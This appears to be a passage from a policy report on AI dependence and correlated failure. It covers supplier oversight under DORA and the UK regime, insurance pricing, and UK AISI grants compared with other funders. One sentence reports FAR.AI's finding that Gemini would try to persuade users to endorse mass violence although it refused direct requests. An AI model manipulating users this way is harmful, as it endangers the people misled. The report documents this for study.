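A firm can list its own suppliers, but only someone with access to every firm's list can see how much the lists overlap. The EU has started to build such an overview for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology failures, and requires them to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that EU supervisors used these registers to help identify the most critical suppliers.

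British regulators rely partly on surveys. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed in the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024, though the two surveys covered different firms. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

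A better map would need information from both AI developers and their customers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know the use but may never hear about the weaknesses. The map should also include what each firm would fall back on if its AI system failed. A health ministry with such a map could have seen that forty hospitals were counting on the same thirty radiologists as backup. The ministry would have to protect the map, since an attacker could use it to choose a target.

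In a joint stress test, a supervisor would give every firm the same scenario, such as losing a major AI company for a week, and ask what each would do. Suppose fifty banks all plan to move to the same second provider, which can take on only 10% more work, but together they would add 30%. The supervisor could then ask some banks to choose another backup or keep more staff. Firms may be too optimistic about their own plans, so it would help to make some of them switch to their backups for an hour during a quiet period.

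Stress tests of this kind deal with outages. To look for shared errors, an auditor could run the same cases through the systems that firms use, with each firm's own instructions and documents, and count how often they give the same wrong answer. The audit should include cases that people find easy, and it would have to be large to catch rare errors. If the systems share a mistake in one case in 1,000, a test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of finding no example. An auditor would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, the audit can only find the kinds of mistakes it tests for, so one written before a new virus appeared might reveal nothing about how the models would handle it.

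Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Staff at one hospital might dismiss two unusual infections, but investigators who see 300 in a national database might trace them to a model that recommends slightly too little antibiotic. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database and governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents. They also want a voluntary, anonymous system for other reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to make medical practice safer and, in their account, helped cause a sharp fall in deaths. But a malpractice claim starts with someone who knows that a patient was harmed, whereas many AI errors may never be noticed, and firms that fear being sued may not report the ones they find.

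### Rules for critical suppliers

The UK and the EU have both given financial regulators direct authority over important technology suppliers. Under the British regime for critical third parties, a regulator usually recommends a supplier for designation. The supplier has three months to respond, and the Treasury decides within another three, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee designated suppliers. Their powers include demanding scenario tests, reports to regulators and affected firms during an incident, and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

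Similarly, under DORA, the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can examine how a designated supplier manages risk, including its security, subcontractors and procedures for reporting incidents (Morgan Lewis, *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers*, 2025).

| | UK regime for critical third parties | EU's DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | Took effect 13 July 2026 | Announced 18 November 2025 |
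| Who designates | The Treasury | The three EU supervisory authorities |
| Suppliers designated | 9 by November 2026 | 19 in the first list |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None in the first list |

Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft appear on both and also develop AI models, but designation doesn't automatically cover everything they sell. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector. Whether that includes a particular AI model depends on which services the Treasury specifies.

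This may change soon. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). European officials indicated at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 that they expected to supervise specialist AI developers directly under DORA, as reported in Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

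It is too early to tell whether either regime prevents failures. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) gives a reason to watch suppliers, but also implies that most failures start elsewhere. British regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of their oversight and have asked for views by 19 January 2027, according to *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026).

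Another weakness is regulators' limited reach abroad. The EU's list includes some European subsidiaries of American companies, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could still be limited. Britain and the EU agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, which helps with suppliers they share but wouldn't have let either overrule the American order against Anthropic's models.

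Both regimes also focus mainly on keeping services running. An AI company could pass every test of its backup systems and still give all its customers the same wrong answer. Both also cover suppliers only for their work with financial firms, so a model that half a country's hospitals depended on would fall outside them if few banks used it. A clause that the British government proposed in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could reach further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

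### What insurers could change

Insurance could give firms a financial reason to prepare, because insurers have to consider how their customers' losses are related. For example, an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a £1 million claim in any year, would pay out an average of £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will total more than £20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers use one model that fails everywhere once a century, the average is the same, but the insurer needs £1 billion in the year the model fails.

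Suppose investors charge 5% a year for keeping that money available. If claims are independent, holding £20 million costs £1 million a year, so each customer pays about £11,000 for cover before other expenses. With the shared model, holding £1 billion costs £50 million a year, and each customer pays about £60,000. An insurer could offer a large discount to customers who used a different model or had a tested fallback, which would give each customer a reason to reduce a danger it would otherwise leave to everyone else. But the discount wouldn't reflect all of the harm, because the insurer doesn't pay for losses outside its policies, such as those of patients whom an overcrowded hospital turns away.

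Few firms face such prices today. Trout and colleagues report that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes may cover the losses without mentioning AI or charging for it. They want regulators to encourage insurers to end silent cover by a set date. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses instead. An exclusion gives a firm that knows about it a strong reason to arrange a backup, but it also leaves the firm to bear a loss that might bankrupt it.

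The risk is hard to price well because insurers normally learn from past claims, which quickly become a poor guide as AI changes. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, and they suggest using safety test results too. Their main historical example, Underwriters Laboratories, is encouraging. Insurers founded it in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. But Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market, and nobody has yet shown that AI premiums change how firms behave.

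Trout and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance to help pay for the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues fear that if insurers suddenly stopped covering AI after a major failure, the economic damage could be far greater than that from the failure itself. A public guarantee could prevent this, but if it were free, firms and insurers would have less reason to avoid depending on one model.

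### Does diversity mean using worse models?

If one model is better than the rest, asking some organisations to use another leads to more mistakes on ordinary days. Suppose a country's hospitals read a million scans a year with a model that misreads 2% of them. Moving half the scans to a model that misreads 3% would cause 5,000 extra misreadings a year. If the better model fails everywhere once every twenty years, halving the number of scans affected by each failure would cause 100,000 extra misreadings, which is too many if the scans can wait a day or two.

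The usual reply is that diversity is needed only where joint failure would do great harm. Advertising agencies can all use the same model to write advertisements, because little harm would follow if it failed for an afternoon. Ambulance dispatch needs more variety, since patients can't wait and one region's crews can't help another's if both are in trouble. Even there, the case for diversity depends on how much less accurate the second model is. If it misread 2.1% of scans in the hospital example, it would add 10,000 misreadings over twenty years instead of 100,000. Diversity doesn't always worsen results, since employers in the simulated labour market described earlier did best with the latest models from five different companies. But the strongest models also seem to share more of their errors, so a mix of them may give less protection against joint failure than a mix that includes weaker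 models.

Using different models to avoid correlated failure can also be unfair to the people served by the weaker ones. If a health ministry assigned a weaker model to half its hospitals to protect the whole country from a rare failure, patients at those hospitals would get worse care every day. It would be fairer, and often cheaper, for every hospital to use the best model for its daily work and keep a different backup, which could be a second model for outages along with staff who still read some of the scans themselves.

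## What has the UK government funded under the name of systemic AI safety?

The UK government has funded 20 short research projects under the name of systemic AI safety, for at most £4 million. Few seem to be mainly about organisations depending on the same AI, or about AI systems failing together. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the programme, later made overreliance and financial instability priorities for a second fund, but there seems to be no public list of what that fund paid for.

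### From Seoul to the first call

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the grants would total up to £8.5 million, and the most promising projects could receive more later. The government chose Shahar Avin, a researcher from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI.

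Until then, AISI had focused on how people might misuse AI models or how models might cause harm by accident. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, explained that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure around the models. AISI planned to start with about 20 exploratory grants and invite larger bids afterwards.

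Applications opened on 15 October 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, presented the grants mainly as a way to build public trust so that Britain could adopt AI faster. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase would use £4 million of the £8.5 million, and the rest would follow "in due course".

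Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, handled the applications. In May the government had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner. The government did not mention the institute in October, and the institute later won one of the grants.

Applications were open for six weeks. According to the AI Safety Institute's official notice, *Systemic Safety Grants*, projects were to start on 5 February 2025 and spend their money within 12 months. A British organisation had to lead each one, but up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad.

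### What the call asked for

The AI Safety Institute described the scope of its grants as "deliberately broad" in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its answers to applicants' questions. A project could study how part of society is vulnerable to advanced AI, collect the data needed to respond, or test a way of making that part more resilient.

It also had to concern the next two to five years. AISI was less interested in very advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. The developments it thought plausible included more industries adopting AI, models acting on users' behalf, and models increasingly interacting with one another. That period runs from late 2026 to late 2029, so it has only just begun, but AI agents are already common.

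To help applicants, the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed five subjects that cut across the economy and ten that belonged to particular sectors. Over- and underreliance was one of the five. AISI asked how much reliance is acceptable, what safety standards should apply, what contingency plans for an AI failure would look like in a particular setting, and how existing power relations affect people's reliance on AI. For example, a junior clerk who doubts an AI system's answer may follow it anyway if the manager who bought the system expects a written reason for every disagreement.

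AISI raised concerns about correlated failure in several sectors. It asked how much AI adds to the risk of "concurrent failure" across transport systems. It warned of large coordinated failures in finance, and suggested that researchers simulate them or work out how insurers could price the risk. It was also concerned that AI tools used by the emergency services might fail together during a crisis.

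AISI also wrote a sample problem statement for applicants, about reliance on AI for legal and medical information. It said that public bodies didn't know how much people used AI for this, had no standard measure of appropriate reliance, and had no scenarios for what heavy use would do to the legal and medical systems. It added that scenario work on advanced AI was still qualitative, whereas climate scientists build numerical models.

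As evidence that society was coming to depend on AI, the sample cited OpenAI's figure that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies used GPT-4. Like the business surveys discussed earlier, this figure counts users but doesn't measure how much they depend on the model.

### Choosing 20 from 300

Universities, businesses and non-profit organisations submitted more than 300 grant applications. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Strengthening AI Resilience*. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist. AISI made the final choice, awarding grants to fewer than 7% of applicants.

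AISI had told applicants that it might choose part of the shortlist by lottery. Some research funders do this because reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but often disagree about which of two good ones is better. AISI didn't mention a lottery in its account of the selection, so it may not have held one.

The panel judged proposals on merit and potential impact, which is a sensible way to find good projects but doesn't ensure that they cover the field. If, for example, 15 of 300 applications were about reliance on AI and the judges ignored subject, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 winners was about reliance. AISI could have corrected for this, since it made the final decisions and had promised to choose in line with the programme's objectives. It hasn't published a breakdown of applications by subject, so it isn't clear whether good proposals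 on reliance were rejected or hardly any were submitted.

### What the 20 projects study

AISI groups the winners under seven themes, including misinformation, privacy and workers. Neither dependence on AI nor correlated failure is among them. The classification below is the author's own and puts each project under one main subject, based on its title and AISI's short descriptions.

| Main subject | Projects | Topic and lead organisation |
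|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | 0 | |
| Correlated failure | 1 | Synthetic data for autonomous vehicles (Coventry) |
| Work skills | 2 | Skills for operating AI-controlled machines (King's College London); workplace capabilities (Queen Mary) |
| Interaction between agents | 3 | Competitive and cooperative games (Edinburgh); telecommunications (Leeds); cooperation among generative agents (King's College London) |
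| Learning from incidents | 1 | Investigating AI failures (Nottingham) |
| Safe use in one sector | 5 | Clinical language models (Newton's Tree); high-hazard industries (Health and Safety Executive); courts (Ulster); the public sector (Cambridge); investment (Edinburgh) |
| Misinformation | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); agents that check information (Oxford) |
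| Security and privacy | 4 | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); confidential use of models (Imperial); smart wearables (Glasgow); locating people from photographs (Southampton) |
| How AI handles hard choices | 1 | Decision support (Oxford) |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | "Resilience and accountability in artificial intelligence navigation" (East Anglia) |

Several projects could reasonably fit in other categories. A study of language models in clinics may well examine how much doctors depend on them, and operators' skills matter partly because they determine who can take over when the AI stops. On a strict count, six projects are about correlated failure, skills or interaction, and together they received at most £1.2 million. Adding the project on incidents and the five on particular sectors brings the total to twelve projects and at most £2.4 million.

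The Coventry project belongs under correlated failure because synthetic data might spread a weakness. Developers of self-driving cars can train them partly on artificial street scenes, which are cheaper than filming real ones and can include rare dangers. But if the program that generates the scenes never shows a wheelchair user crossing at night, cars trained on those scenes may be bad at recognising one. If several otherwise unrelated manufacturers bought scenes from the same supplier, their cars could share that weakness.

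The projects on agents concern failures that arise when agents interact. For example, two agents managing a telephone network might each notice congestion and move their traffic to the same spare line, overloading it. AISI says the research on games is about how competition or collusion might emerge without anyone designing it. The simulated traders described earlier also learned to hold back without anyone designing them to.

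At least one award is hard to reconcile with the call, which excluded work on models themselves. AISI describes its theme on AI decisions as exploring "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory", so that AI systems choose more safely. The project that best fits this description is by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes says that people increasingly consult AI about life-changing decisions, and that the project is building a system to recognise a hard choice and help a person structure it. The research may be valuable, and such a tool could discourage people from simply taking the machine's answer, but the project is still mainly an attempt to build better AI.

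Adel Bibi's project, also at Oxford, is another borderline case. It aims to test and certify agents that send emails, make bank payments or book travel. Knowing that an agent is safe is useful to a bank, but the bank still wouldn't know what would happen if ten thousand customers used the same agent. However, AISI had listed infrastructure for AI agents among its example subjects, so Bibi had good reason to think the project was eligible.

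### Five projects close to the subject

Carl Macrae, a professor of organisational behaviour at Nottingham, leads a project to develop ways of investigating AI failures and learning from them. He had already argued in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* that people who govern AI safety should learn from air crash investigators, whom colleagues call tin kickers. One of the paper's examples is a bias in a widely used diagnostic system, which could harm many patients.

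Investigators of such a failure would need to know which version of the model gave the answer, what instructions the hospital had added, and whether other hospitals had received the same answer. Crash investigators can generally examine an aircraft's wreckage and flight recorders, but the developer might have replaced the model since the failure, and investigators could then test the old version only if the developer had kept a copy. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what hospitals and model companies must record.

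The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led a project with Emlyn Square on high-hazard industries, which run sites such as oil refineries and chemical plants where one mistake can kill people both on and off the site. HSE's list of completed work now includes research, supported by AISI, on AI and process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases) at such sites.

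HSE's plans for 2026/27 include a study more directly about overreliance, which will investigate how "cognitive offloading", or leaving one's thinking to a tool, affects human performance in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. HSE doesn't attribute this study to the AISI grant, but moving from one to the other within two years is roughly what a seed grant is meant to help a regulator do. HSE can act on what it learns, because British law already requires employers to assess AI's risks to health and safety at work.

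At King's College London, Caitlin Bentley works with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, on the skills people need to run machines controlled by AI. AISI's mention of research on "the impact of automation on operator skills" seems to refer to this project. Someone who supervises an uncrewed boat may take the controls only when the software can't handle the conditions, perhaps in a storm, after months of watching it work well. Deskilling is especially difficult to manage in this situation because the operator has to handle the hardest cases with very little practice.

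Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary, Work for AI Safety, looks at the workplace from the employees' side. AISI mentions training union members about AI risks, which is probably a reference to this project. Employees are often the first to see that a system is going wrong, but they may not report it if they think a complaint will be held against them. Training would help them recognise a fault but would do less to protect them if they report it, which may be why a union is a useful partner.

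Haris Shuaib's company, Newton's Tree, won its grant for a project called Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight (LLM stands for large language model). Hospitals that use these models need a way to detect the silent degradation described earlier. A method that worked in one hospital would be even more useful if several hospitals shared their measurements, because a simultaneous drop in performance would suggest a problem with the model rather than with local staff or patients.

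Searches found no published report of results from the incident and high-hazard projects. The searches did not cover the other 18 projects, some of which may have published. More results should appear, because the grant terms require recipients to make every reasonable effort to share what they learn with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence. Academic papers also often come out a year or more after the research ends.

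### The Challenge Fund

The institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, shortly after changing its name. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the new money reflected the institute's "renewed security focus". The fund still covered systemic risk. Among its reasons for the fund, the government listed human oversight of autonomous systems and the possibility that AI might fail or be misused in financial markets, health care or energy grids.

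Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for between 25 and 100 projects. Researchers abroad could now apply without a British lead.

AISI also set up a Societal Resilience team. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the team's work as new for 2025 and lists what it hoped to model, including "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" and instability in markets or communications caused by interacting agents. The team then settled on four priorities, which the AI Security Institute said it was funding through the Challenge Fund:

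- critical overreliance
- emotional dependence
- fraud and crime
- financial system instability

The team chose risks that current or near-term AI could cause and that it thought it could track and reduce. This gave researchers a much clearer target than the first call's fifteen example subjects. The team planned to find out where people use AI, including uses their employers haven't approved, to develop warning indicators, and to stress-test possible remedies. It also planned to study how harm to individuals could cascade into a wider crisis, which is the part of the work closest to what financial regulators mean by systemic risk.

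The government promised to announce the fund's successful projects within 12 weeks, but applicants could wait about 30. The timetable on the AI Security Institute (AISI) grants page allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting, typically four to six for completing a full application, and another 12 for the decision. AISI also intended to pay most researchers only at the end of their projects, so a small charity might have to cover £200,000 in costs before being paid.

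After three months, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had received more than a hundred applications to its Challenge Fund. It explained at that point, in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, that it had switched to monthly payments in response to complaints from applicants. The fund closed on 1 August 2025 (AI Security Institute, 2025).

Searches found no published list of awards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fund paid for any work on critical overreliance or financial instability, or how much. Some of AISI's own research is easier to find. Its study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, described earlier, helps map where AI is in use, and its survey on emotional support addressed another of the four priorities.

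### The second phase

AISI planned the Systemic AI Safety Grants in two phases from the start. It intended to judge the first phase mainly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in the second, and whether grantees and others came to share an understanding of the field. As of December 2026, nearly two years after the planned start, AISI does not appear to have opened a second phase or explained why it hasn't.

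At least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million announced in Seoul is therefore hard to trace. The Challenge Fund was worth a similar amount and covered some of the same topics, so it may have replaced the second phase. But the government described it as new funding and didn't connect the two.

Sixty-two proposals passed peer review in the first phase but were not funded. The remaining £4.5 million could have funded 22 of them at the full £200,000 each, or continued four of the finished projects at £1 million each.

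A general lack of money doesn't seem to explain the delay either. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government's October 2026 budget package included an additional £120 million for AISI, more than 25 times the missing sum. The government cited cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and it isn't clear whether any of the money will go to research on dependence. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that AISI expects to run more academic grant programmes, but doesn't specify what they will cover.

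### Compared with the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched a much larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It funds research on how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. The programme began with just over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

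| | Systemic AI Safety Grants, first phase | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | Up to £4 million | £5 million | £27 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not published | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | No list found | 60 |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |

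The Alignment Project had nearly seven times as much money as the first systemic phase. Its average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic project. About 7% of applicants to each programme were successful, so the difference in money is not simply due to a shortage of people who wanted to study systemic safety.

These totals are a poor guide to the British government's own priorities, however, because much of the Alignment Project's money came from elsewhere. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, more than the cost of the first phase of systemic safety funding. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI's announcement doesn't give the British government's share.

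Research on dependence on AI needs public money more than alignment research does. AI companies have a clear reason to fund alignment research, since they can use it to improve their products. They have much less reason to fund a study of how a hospital would manage without those products, and the hospital has little reason to fund a study that would mostly help others. The Societal Resilience team justifies its own existence in a similar way, arguing that government can study questions that might otherwise go unstudied.

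Better alignment would reduce some of the risks in this report, because a model that does what its users intend should cause fewer accidents. Alignment wouldn't help with a power cut at a data centre or a government order to withdraw a model. As models become more trustworthy, organisations are likely to give them more work, so losing them would be more disruptive.

### Was the money spread too thinly?

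No published criticism of the choice of projects turned up, but there is a fairly strong case against it. Twenty projects covered almost as many subjects, and findings about smart glasses can't be combined with findings about judges. The hardest questions about dependence also need more time and access than a small grant allows. Researchers would have to follow new recruits for years to learn whether they become worse at finding faults, and would need access to the AI systems of all fifty banks to learn whether those systems make the same mistakes. A project with £200,000 and 12 months could only prepare for such research.

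It was reasonable for AISI to make many small grants in 2024, because nobody knew which lines of research would work. It also wanted to gather ideas from outside government and support groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". If each idea has an independent 10% chance of deserving a large investment, twenty grants of £200,000 have an 88% chance of including at least one such idea, while four grants of £1 million have a 34% chance.

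That calculation depends on a small project being enough to show whether an idea is good, which is less likely for slow processes such as deskilling. It also depends on somebody funding the large investment afterwards. A funder that makes twenty small grants and doesn't follow up the successful ones gets only twenty small studies, so the apparent lack of a second phase is a more serious problem than the breadth of the first.

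AISI could also have learned more from the variety of projects by asking some of the teams the same questions. Those working on clinics, refineries, courts, local government and telephone networks could each have estimated how long their service would keep running if its AI stopped working, and how many people could take over the work. Five rough estimates in the same units would have been a start on mapping Britain's dependence on AI, which still hasn't been done. AISI required all its grantees to attend regular meetings, where the teams could have agreed on how to make the estimates.

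## How have other funders approached these risks?

Other funders have promised far more money than the UK government to make society resilient to AI, but few of their published aims or awards mention overreliance, correlated failure or dependence on a few suppliers. The largest programmes pay for protection against attacks, research on jobs, or wider use of AI in public services. This spending could reduce organisations' exposure to AI failures in some cases and increase it in others.

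### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In early 2026, its board chair, Taylor, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* at least $1 billion over the following year for disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". At that time, the resilience programme had three areas: children and young people, biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs), and the safety of AI models.

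By June, the programme had a fourth area, cyber defence. The programme's head, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would expand to other areas over time. The $130 million is roughly 25 times the cost of the first phase of the UK's systemic grants.

None of the four areas covers dependence on a few AI companies. Model safety comes closest to covering shared errors, because it includes independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure for checking that they work safely in practice. But an institution could test every leading model separately without counting how often they all gave the same wrong answer. The work on young people could include overreliance, since Zaremba wants research on how AI affects learning. An experiment like the Turkish school trial described earlier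 would presumably fit.

Zaremba compares AI to electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing made it safer. Reliance on electricity later created a second danger. A power cut now threatens a modern hospital more than a bare wire does, so hospitals keep generators. The Foundation's four areas mostly address the first kind of danger, the harm that AI causes directly. Research on what backup hospitals need for when their AI fails would also suit a programme named for resilience.

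Work on reducing dependence on AI might not suit the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, which the foundation describes on its website as support for "practical technical solutions". Some remedies for dependence are technical, such as software that switches between models, but others involve staffing, training and agreements between hospitals about who gets help first.

The Foundation's spending has grown quickly. It awarded about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). These figures cover all its programmes, and recipients can't hire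 anyone with the approved money until it is paid out.

The Foundation has been fairly open about some of these grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described several of the projects. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 non-profits sharing another $50 million. Searches found no similar list for the resilience programme, so outsiders can't tell whether any of its $130 million went to work on dependence. One per cent of that sum would pay for about five projects at the UK programme's maximum of £200,000 each.

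### Money for jobs research

In June 2026, Anthropic promised more than €170 million (about $200 million) to study how AI affects jobs. Euronews' *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reports that the company also published a plan for governments to follow if AI sharply raises unemployment.

Under the financial regulators' test described earlier, job losses are systemic only if they stop an essential service, and a study of unemployment need not examine whether they do.

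Researchers could still learn about dependence from the same data. If a hospital group cut its radiologists from 100 to 60 after introducing AI, an economist studying jobs would want to know what happened to the 40 who left, while someone planning for an AI outage would want to know how many of the remaining 60 could read a full day's scans unaided. A research team that already had the hospital group's staffing records could study both questions for little more than the cost of studying one.

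### Money that could increase dependence

OpenAI, the company, made a much larger commitment on 3 September 2026, when its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion to help people who protect essential services from cyberattacks. The sum covers subsidised access to OpenAI's own security models and products, training, technical support and partnerships, so it isn't comparable to $1 billion in research grants.

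The initiative could do a lot of good, since many water utilities and small hospitals can't afford expert security staff. But if they all use the same tool, they could all miss the same flaws. Suppose 500 utilities all have the same 100 security flaws. If each used a separate tool that missed 3% of flaws, and the tools missed different ones, each flaw would remain at about 15 utilities, leaving 1,500 unfixed flaws in total. If they all used one better tool that missed only 1%, only 500 would remain, but they would be the same flaw at every utility, and an attacker who found it could get into all of them. Paying for a second check with an unrelated tool at the most critical sites would reduce this danger and keep most of the benefit.

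In 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use the most advanced AI in services such as public health. Faster services are valuable, but a city that replaces its benefits clerks with AI may be unable to process claims if the AI fails. Grants like this could sensibly require each city to work out how it would pay claimants if the model were unavailable for a week. The answers would also give researchers comparable figures from many cities, which hardly anyone has collected.

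Other funders leave recipients freer to choose their supplier. The 163 organisations in the OpenAI Foundation's community programme may use any company's AI, or none. Humanity AI (2026), which supports community-led work on AI, opened a $10 million call in September for American non-profit organisations. When AI models are central to a project, the call prioritises work with open-weight or open-source models over closed ones, which should make recipients less dependent on any one supplier. The call also covers education and work, so a trade union that wants to study how its members could keep their skills might have a reasonable case for a grant.

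### Smaller research programmes

The AI Safety Fund comes closer to the UK programme in size and purpose. Its main corporate backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million between them. They had responded to calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents.

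Two of the 11 projects appear from their titles to concern failures of interaction. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight of networks of agents. A third project, at Morgan State University, compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. That study could reveal overreliance if some participants got used to the tools and then lost them, but a simple comparison of two groups would mainly measure how useful the tools are.

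Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, made five AI grants worth just over $1 million in the first half of 2026. None was for research on overreliance, but *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) mentions reliance as a reason to study manipulation. If people leave more decisions to AI, a model that can talk them into harmful beliefs becomes more dangerous. The largest grant, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company cut the rate at which Gemini complied by over 50 percentage points.

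The smallest of the five grants, $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, may be the most useful for studying correlated failure. It was for a public dashboard that presents AI test results in a common format. Kim and colleagues could measure shared errors only because two leaderboards had published suitable results. If the dashboard included each model's answers to individual questions, researchers could repeat that work with many more models.

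Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, because it thought political support for them had weakened. The October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which suggests this fear was exaggerated, unless campaigning like this helped secure the money.

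OpenAI has also funded policy research. In August 2026, it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applicants and divided $1 million among them, along with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists five of the projects under resilience. They concern AI that improves itself, international information-sharing about biological risks, AI safety training for national security staff, simulations of government policy, and the quality of debate in South Korea's parliament. None of the five is about dependence on AI. The 14 teams received an average of about $71,000 in cash and had six months to work, so they could hardly have followed workers or hospitals for long.

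OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, are putting $15 million in money and resources into a programme for mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI. OpenAI's own collection of mathematics contained 719 manuscripts in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The programme is relevant to overreliance because if other researchers build on AI results faster than anyone can understand them, an important field could come to rely on work that few people can judge. Mathematicians have an advantage in checking AI's work because a computer can verify many proofs step by step, which it can't do for a diagnosis or a loan decision.

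### The programmes compared

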